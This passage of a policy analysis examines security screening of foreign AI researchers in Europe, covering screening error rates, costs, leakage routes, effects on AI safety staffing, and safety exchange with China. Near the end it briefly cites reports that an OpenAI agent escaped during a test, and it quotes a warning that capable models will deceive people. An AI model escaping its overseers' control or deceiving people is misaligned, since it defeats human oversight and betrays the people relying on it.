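Suppose that 20 of the 8,000 would pass on damaging knowledge, and that screening flags half of them and 2% of everyone else. It would then flag 10 dangerous researchers, miss the other 10, and wrongly flag about 160 harmless ones. Only about 6% of the 170 people flagged would be a real risk, so if every flag led to a refusal, the state would turn away 16 harmless researchers for each dangerous one.

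The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Screened | Real risks caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8,000 | 10 of 20 | 160 | 6% |
| The check catches 90% of real risks | 8,000 | 18 of 20 | 160 | 10% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.5% | 8,000 | 10 of 20 | 40 | 20% |
| There are 100 real risks | 8,000 | 50 of 100 | 158 | 24% |
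| Narrow screening that covers 16 of the 20 | 1,000 | 8 of 20 | 20 | 29% |
| Narrow screening that covers 2 of the 20 | 1,000 | 1 of 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Narrow screening that covers 16 of the 20, catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 1% | 1,000 | 12 of 20 | 10 | 55% |

Dangerous people are so rare that catching more of them hardly changes the share of flags that are wrong. Flagging fewer harmless people lowers that share much more. This probably requires experts who can examine each case properly, and they are scarce. With 1,000 cases instead of 8,000, the same experts would have eight times as long for each. Narrow screening could therefore plausibly catch more dangerous people than broad screening while wrongly refusing far fewer harmless ones.

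This works only if the 1,000 positions are the ones that dangerous applicants want. A list that covers only 2 of the 20 dangerous applicants is about as good as picking positions at random, and the state then catches one person a year. For AI, this favours naming particular projects, such as those with military data. Listing all of machine learning would mean screening hundreds of harmless applicants, but leaving out AI entirely might miss the drone project. KNAW called systematic screening of large groups of foreign researchers too imprecise, and the example supports that view unless real risks are much more common than 20 in 8,000.

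A flag does not have to lead to a refusal. The university or the state could ask the applicant for an explanation, or offer a project without sensitive data, and many of the 160 might then get the job. A low share of correct flags can also be acceptable, depending on the research. Sixteen wrong refusals may be reasonable if the screening also keeps one person away from missile guidance, but they would be hard to justify in a group that publishes everything it does.

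The education ministry estimated that the 2025 bill would cost institutions €32 million once and then €8.1 million a year. If screening caught ten people a year, as in the example, the yearly costs alone would come to €810,000 per person caught. The universities thought the estimate was too low, and it leaves out what the state would spend on the screening itself. Whether that is expensive depends on how much damage each person would have done, which nobody has estimated.

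### Where refused applicants go

Applicants refused by Delft can look for research jobs elsewhere. Some of those rejected by Dutch universities already find work in other European countries, and the universities warn that they may then get access to Dutch knowledge through joint European projects. The universities do not say how many do. They were arguing against the bill, so they had a reason to stress such cases, but it would be surprising if none occurred, given how much the rules differ between countries.

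How well a refusal protects knowledge depends on what the applicant would have learned. If a Delft group holds an unpublished dataset from a defence partner, refusing an applicant who then moves to Milan keeps the dataset from them, unless Milan is also a partner in the project. If the applicant mainly wanted to learn how to train large models, dozens of European groups can teach that, so the refusal only changes where they learn it. Most academic AI is closer to the second case, while a rare laboratory machine would be closer to the first.

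Knowledge can also leak through companies, which the 2025 bill did not cover. The Dutch government has looked at measures for foreign knowledge workers more generally. According to a paper on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's website for official documents, measures aimed only at people from outside the EU would be too vulnerable in court. The government would therefore face the same legal obstacle as with universities.

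A company may do its own checks, and one with valuable trade secrets has good reason to. The gap is therefore probably smaller at a large chip-machine maker than at a small start-up that urgently needs to hire.

### Publication, pressure and hacking

The Dutch universities see only two arguments for screening people whose results will be published anyway. These people see the knowledge before others do, and they learn things that never appear in print. The universities consider this a limited risk that does not justify the law.

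AI research groups often post their papers within months, so early access to their work is rarely of much use to an army. One exception is when a group uses AI to find a flaw in widely used software and waits for the maker to repair it before publishing. The flaw is most useful to an attacker during those months.

The universities are too quick to dismiss knowledge that is never published. This knowledge includes practical know-how, which is the main basis of the case for screening AI researchers, and the universities offer no evidence that it is unimportant.

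A background check cannot identify people who become a risk only after they start work. The universities give the example of a researcher whose home country puts pressure on them after they arrive. U-Today, the University of Twente's news site, reported in 2023 that the Chinese embassy was asking PhD candidates on scholarships to report on their progress, although the candidates did not take this very seriously.

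Foreign services can also create the pressure themselves, even on Dutch citizens with spotless records. Erasmus Magazine's *Universities to researchers* describes warnings that someone travelling to a conference could be arrested on false drug charges or blamed for a road accident. This can happen in the Netherlands too. Universities have asked their security advisers to explain the danger to researchers, and the main advice is to tell the employer as soon as possible.

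RAND's proposal to screen people more than once would help if a researcher had taken a second post abroad since the first check. It would do little about blackmail, which leaves no trace in a CV, so the university depends on the researcher to report it. Someone who expects to lose access to the lab, or a residence permit, after reporting a threat to their parents may well keep quiet. Repeated checks could therefore make matters worse if universities treat everyone who reports pressure as a suspect.

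Screening job applicants doesn't stop hackers, who can steal knowledge without being hired. In their 2022 threat assessment, the Dutch services called companies, knowledge institutions and researchers targets of digital attack campaigns meant to steal advanced technology, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Secret services warn of knowledge leaks*. The trained models, code and data of an AI group are all files, so a thief who copies them gets a large part of what the group has. An employee can also explain why the code works and what the group tried before. A state that wants both the files and the explanations will try to use both hackers and employees, so screening keeps some of its value even if the servers are insecure. But for a group with weak passwords and a valuable model, fixing the passwords should come first.

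### Deterrence and the wider policy

Screening may also discourage dangerous people from applying, as the Dutch government expected of its law, and a count of the people caught leaves them out. If 40 dangerous people would apply without screening and only 20 apply with it, deterrence alone has prevented 20 attempts. Screening could then be worthwhile even if it misses half of the dangerous people who still apply.

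The argument that screening deters people from leaking knowledge is serious, but the deterrent seems weak. A refused applicant loses little and can apply in another country right away. A state that sends people deliberately can choose someone with a clean record or help to create such a record. Screening probably discourages people with an obvious military degree more than well-prepared agents. It also discourages harmless applicants, and nobody has measured either effect in Europe. The May 2025 law that made some leaks a crime threatens a heavier penalty than refusal, but prosecutors can rarely reach someone who has already gone home.

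A better defence of screening is that it was only meant to be the last part of a wider policy. Universities are also supposed to examine their partners, secure their networks and limit access to sensitive files, so screening only has to cover the people who still need that access. Even the Dutch universities, which called the 2025 bill false security, wrote that checks by an independent government body could be a valuable addition, because universities lack the powers and information to do them.

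In the same response, they suggested starting with only researchers in a few clearly defined, highly sensitive fields. The narrower plan now under study is quite close to this. If a university first puts its military drone data on a separate server, the state needs to screen four people instead of the whole AI department, and much of the protection would come from the server.

### What the records can show

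The Dutch universities call their measures demonstrably effective because they reject hundreds of researchers and PhD candidates a year. This number shows that the universities act on their policies, but not how many of the people they rejected would have leaked anything. A team that rejected applicants at random could report the same number.

The other figures have similar limits. The British government publishes its refusals, Aarhus has counted its rejections, and the Dutch taskforce reports its warnings, but these figures do not show what the refused people would have done. The survey by de Boer and colleagues comes closest to evaluating Dutch policy, but institutions rated their own procedures in it. There appears to be no public estimate of how many leaks screening has prevented in any of these countries.

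Some of the information is secret for good reasons. If the intelligence services explained how they had recognised a false CV, the next applicant would write a more convincing one. Details of a refusal could identify the person refused, who may have done nothing wrong. Universities also have a self-interested reason to keep quiet, because leaks damage their reputation. In many cases there is nothing to disclose, because nothing goes missing when someone leaves with know-how in their head.

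Researchers could still learn more by tracing people with military-linked degrees whom European AI groups hired before the checks became strict, and using their later publications to count how many went on to work for a military institute. If almost none did, most refusals of similar applicants today are probably mistakes. With the universities' help, researchers could also trace refused applicants to see how many found the same kind of work elsewhere in Europe. Both studies would miss people who stopped publishing, as those in secret military research may well do. An oversight body with access to the services' files would have to count them, and it could publish the totals without names.

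## Effects on the capacity for AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Nobody appears to have measured whether screening reduces their number in Europe. Published refusal figures don't separate AI from other subjects, let alone safety from the rest of AI, so any estimate has to start from the size of the field and guesses about who gets hired.

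### How large the European field is

The measured size of European AI safety research depends heavily on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country where the authors work. Germany has 2,588, the United Kingdom 2,471, France 1,159 and Italy 1,047, compared with 11,829 for the United States and 6,772 for China. The Netherlands is not among the top ten countries. The Technical University of Munich, with 340 articles, is the only European university among the ten most productive organisations.

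These totals overlap, because an article with authors in Munich and London counts for both countries. The Georgetown researchers who did the count also chose not to limit it to existential risks, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide do technical safety research and another 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. Its technical list includes only one European university, Cambridge, with 15 people, while the British government's AI Security Institute has 50. The numbers are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader calculated from earlier revisions that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher.

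Both counts can be roughly right. A Munich group that makes image recognition more robust may appear in the article count but not in a list of organisations dedicated to AI safety. The field is also growing faster than any directory can be updated. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers at the AI conferences it examined rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

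In the Netherlands, much of the visible AI safety activity is student organising. Müller, who directs Safe AI Netherlands, lists chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. An older forum post, *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, also mentions initiatives in Delft and Eindhoven. Such groups often run introductory courses, so they are better evidence about future applicants than about current research posts.

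There seem to be no public figures on the nationality of researchers in European safety groups, but China is an obvious place to look for candidates. Its output of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and Tsinghua University, with 588 articles, is second only to Carnegie Mellon. A professor in Europe seeking a PhD candidate with safety publications will probably get some good applications from Beijing.

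### How many posts screening could affect

Suppose European universities have 100 four-year PhD and postdoc posts in AI safety and fill each one once every four years. One in five of the chosen candidates has ties to a high-risk country and gets a full security check. The universities reject 9% of those they check, and 10% of the candidates who pass take another job while they wait for the result.

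Only the 9% figure, the rejection rate at Aarhus, comes from real data, and it may not apply to people a professor has already picked. The other numbers are invented, so the table shows different values for them.

| Assumptions | Posts | Candidates checked | Rejected | Lost while waiting | First choices lost in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
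| Two in five candidates need a check | 100 | 40 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| The university rejects 25%, and 20% of the rest leave | 100 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Departments refuse everyone with such ties | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The field is ten times as large | 1,000 | 200 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

In the starting example, the field loses about one first-choice candidate a year. An informal ban on candidates from a whole country does more than five times as much damage, and some Dutch departments have reportedly gradually adopted one after a single negative opinion. For a safety group, how colleagues react to the security team may matter more than how strict the team is.

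In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise others, so they hire very selectively and turn away promising newcomers. A university that loses its preferred PhD candidate can therefore often fill the post with another good one.

Refusing a candidate for a senior post can also leave junior posts empty. If a university cannot hire a group leader who would have supervised four PhD candidates, and nobody else is suitable, all five posts stay empty. That one refusal causes a greater loss than all the losses in the starting example combined.

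Delay does less harm when candidates are willing to wait. If all 20 start eight weeks late, the field loses 160 weeks of work, or about three of the 400 person-years in the example. Delay is worse for short visits. The Research on Research Institute's *Research security meets Open Science* warns that slow clearance can prevent a visiting researcher from coming, and that a missed funding deadline can change what people study.

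Europe as a whole does not lose rejected candidates who find a post at another European university. This is part of what Wonkhe's *Are we reducing research security risk, or just shifting it around?* calls a "waterbed effect".

### Why safety work falls under the same lists

The technology lists cover methods, and safety researchers use the same methods as other AI researchers. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests can involve reinforcement learning, and looking for signs of deception inside a model requires studying deep neural networks. Under the Dutch bill's Article 5 test, the aim of making a system safer would not have exempted a project.

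Screening makes little sense as a security measure for most safety research. A PhD candidate who studies a freely downloadable model and publishes the results would gain little know-how beyond what any machine-learning group teaches.

The case for protecting tests of dangerous capabilities is much stronger. Testers checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need expert questions, reference answers and a record of the model's most useful replies, all of which could be valuable to an attacker. A reliable method of getting past the safeguards of a widely used chatbot could also be valuable to an attacker, at least until the developer fixes the weakness.

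In August 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* to examine AI models that design proteins or predict the structure of biological molecules. The researcher would check whether good results on a computer carry over to laboratory experiments, and test whether safeguards can limit the models' dangerous abilities. The institute warned applicants of "dual-use sensitivity" and required a high level of clearance.

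Even here, not everyone on a project needs access to the dangerous material. A PhD candidate could use harmless chemistry questions to develop the statistics for scoring such a test, while a colleague with clearance runs the actual test.

### Who can work at government AI institutes

Government institutes employ a large share of Europe's safety researchers, and their rules differ from universities' rules. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page sets out the general British conditions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sets stricter conditions for a post in its defence and security programme. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists the conditions for the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

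| Post | Nationality | Clearance | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, technical | Almost any, with visa sponsorship | Depends on the role | Usually at least 2 years in the UK for the lower levels of vetting and 10 for the highest |
| AI Security Institute, non-technical | Civil service rules, which Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status can meet | Depends on the role | As above |
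| AI Security Institute, biological models | Possibly any | Security Clearance and Developed Vetting, the highest level | Normally 5 years for the former and about 10 for the latter |
| Alan Turing Institute, defence and security | Applicants state their current nationality and their nationality at birth | Developed Vetting | 10 years, or an explanation |
| EU AI Office, contract staff | EU citizens only | None among the eligibility conditions | None among the eligibility conditions |

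For the British biology post, the residence condition could exclude more people than nationality. A Dutch biologist who arrived in Britain last year normally could not meet it, but a Chinese citizen who has lived in London for ten years could, although they might still fail the vetting. The rule makes sense if officials can check only what someone did in Britain, but it excludes nearly everyone recruited from abroad.

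The AI Office expects to fill about 40 contract posts in 2027, budget permitting, and is looking for specialists in interpretability, alignment and testing models for weaknesses, among others. Applicants must have EU citizenship. Without it, a researcher from Tehran cannot apply even after passing every check in Delft, and neither can a British or American researcher.

The EU AI Office's citizenship requirement seems to have hurt its hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, reported that the requirement and informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities had slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits technical staff from almost anywhere, had grown to about 250 people, around 90 of them technical. But Transformer also blamed low pay and a hiring procedure that takes months, and the British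 institute started with more than twice the money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the citizenship requirement.

The AI Office has since grown to more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the narrow headcount of the field is even roughly right, that unit is larger than any university safety group in Europe.

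### Access to models that open groups cannot get

Screening may also help safety research, because secure institutions can get material that open ones would be refused. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that they will have access to several frontier models before release. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reports. An ordinary university group usually has to wait until a model is public, which is too late to influence the decision to release it.

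On this view, a university with locked systems and vetted staff could persuade a company to share an unreleased model, or a government to share test data on biological weapons, and might then do more useful safety work even with slightly fewer people. This is plausible for tests of dangerous capabilities, where researchers might otherwise have no access to the models or data.

However, these examples all involve public bodies, and companies may cooperate with them for that reason. Since August 2026, companies have also been legally required to answer the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The British institute says that not all its roles require vetting, so it can evidently get early access without vetting everyone. A company that lends out a valuable model will presumably care at least as much about who can copy the files as about who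 has been vetted.

A company that gives researchers access to its models may also restrict what they can publish. A group that tests unreleased models might accept this in return for access and be better off, while a group that works only on open models would lose candidates to screening and gain nothing from it.

### Safety exchange with China

European and Chinese scientists have kept talking about AI safety while their governments tightened research security. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, where scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed a declaration. The declaration calls on states to recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

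Chinese and European experts also have smaller channels for contact. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue hosted four unofficial meetings between them in 2024 and 2025, which CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched a research network on AI development and governance (AIR Net, 2025).

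The main argument for protecting this exchange is that an accident or a misused model in one country can harm others. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. A longer Chinese version from CISS proposes that cooperation start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. It cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during a test and that people regained control with the help of an open Chinese model. Xiao works for a Chinese institute with an interest in fewer restrictions, and the longer version also calls for governments to avoid new sanctions before talks.

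Former American officials have made a similar case from self-interest, saying that safety talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that by September the two governments were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite accusations of AI theft.

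Some leading Chinese scientists also seem to share their Western colleagues' worries about advanced AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan help lead China's AI safety body, founded in June 2025. However, MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, was looking for encouraging signs. Statements by prominent scientists also do not show what the Chinese armed forces would do with a useful method.

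The case for caution is that harmful knowledge may leave the EU unchecked. In an interview published by ISDP (2026), the research-security analyst Jeff Stoff says that transfers of knowledge from the EU have gone "largely unnoticed or unmitigated". He was speaking about technology in general, but some safety knowledge can also do harm. Someone who learns how to remove a model's dangerous abilities may also learn how to restore them, and a friendly partner at a Chinese university may be unable to refuse if the state asks for the files.

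The declaration and the dialogues carry little of this risk, since nobody needs access to a European lab to discuss an incident or sign a statement. Screening affects the exchange mainly when someone wants to work in Europe. A Chinese PhD candidate who spends four years in a European safety group and then goes home takes know-how along, but may also become someone European colleagues can call when a model in Beijing behaves unexpectedly. That contact is probably worth more than the know-how for a project on open models, but probably not for one on biological weapons tests.
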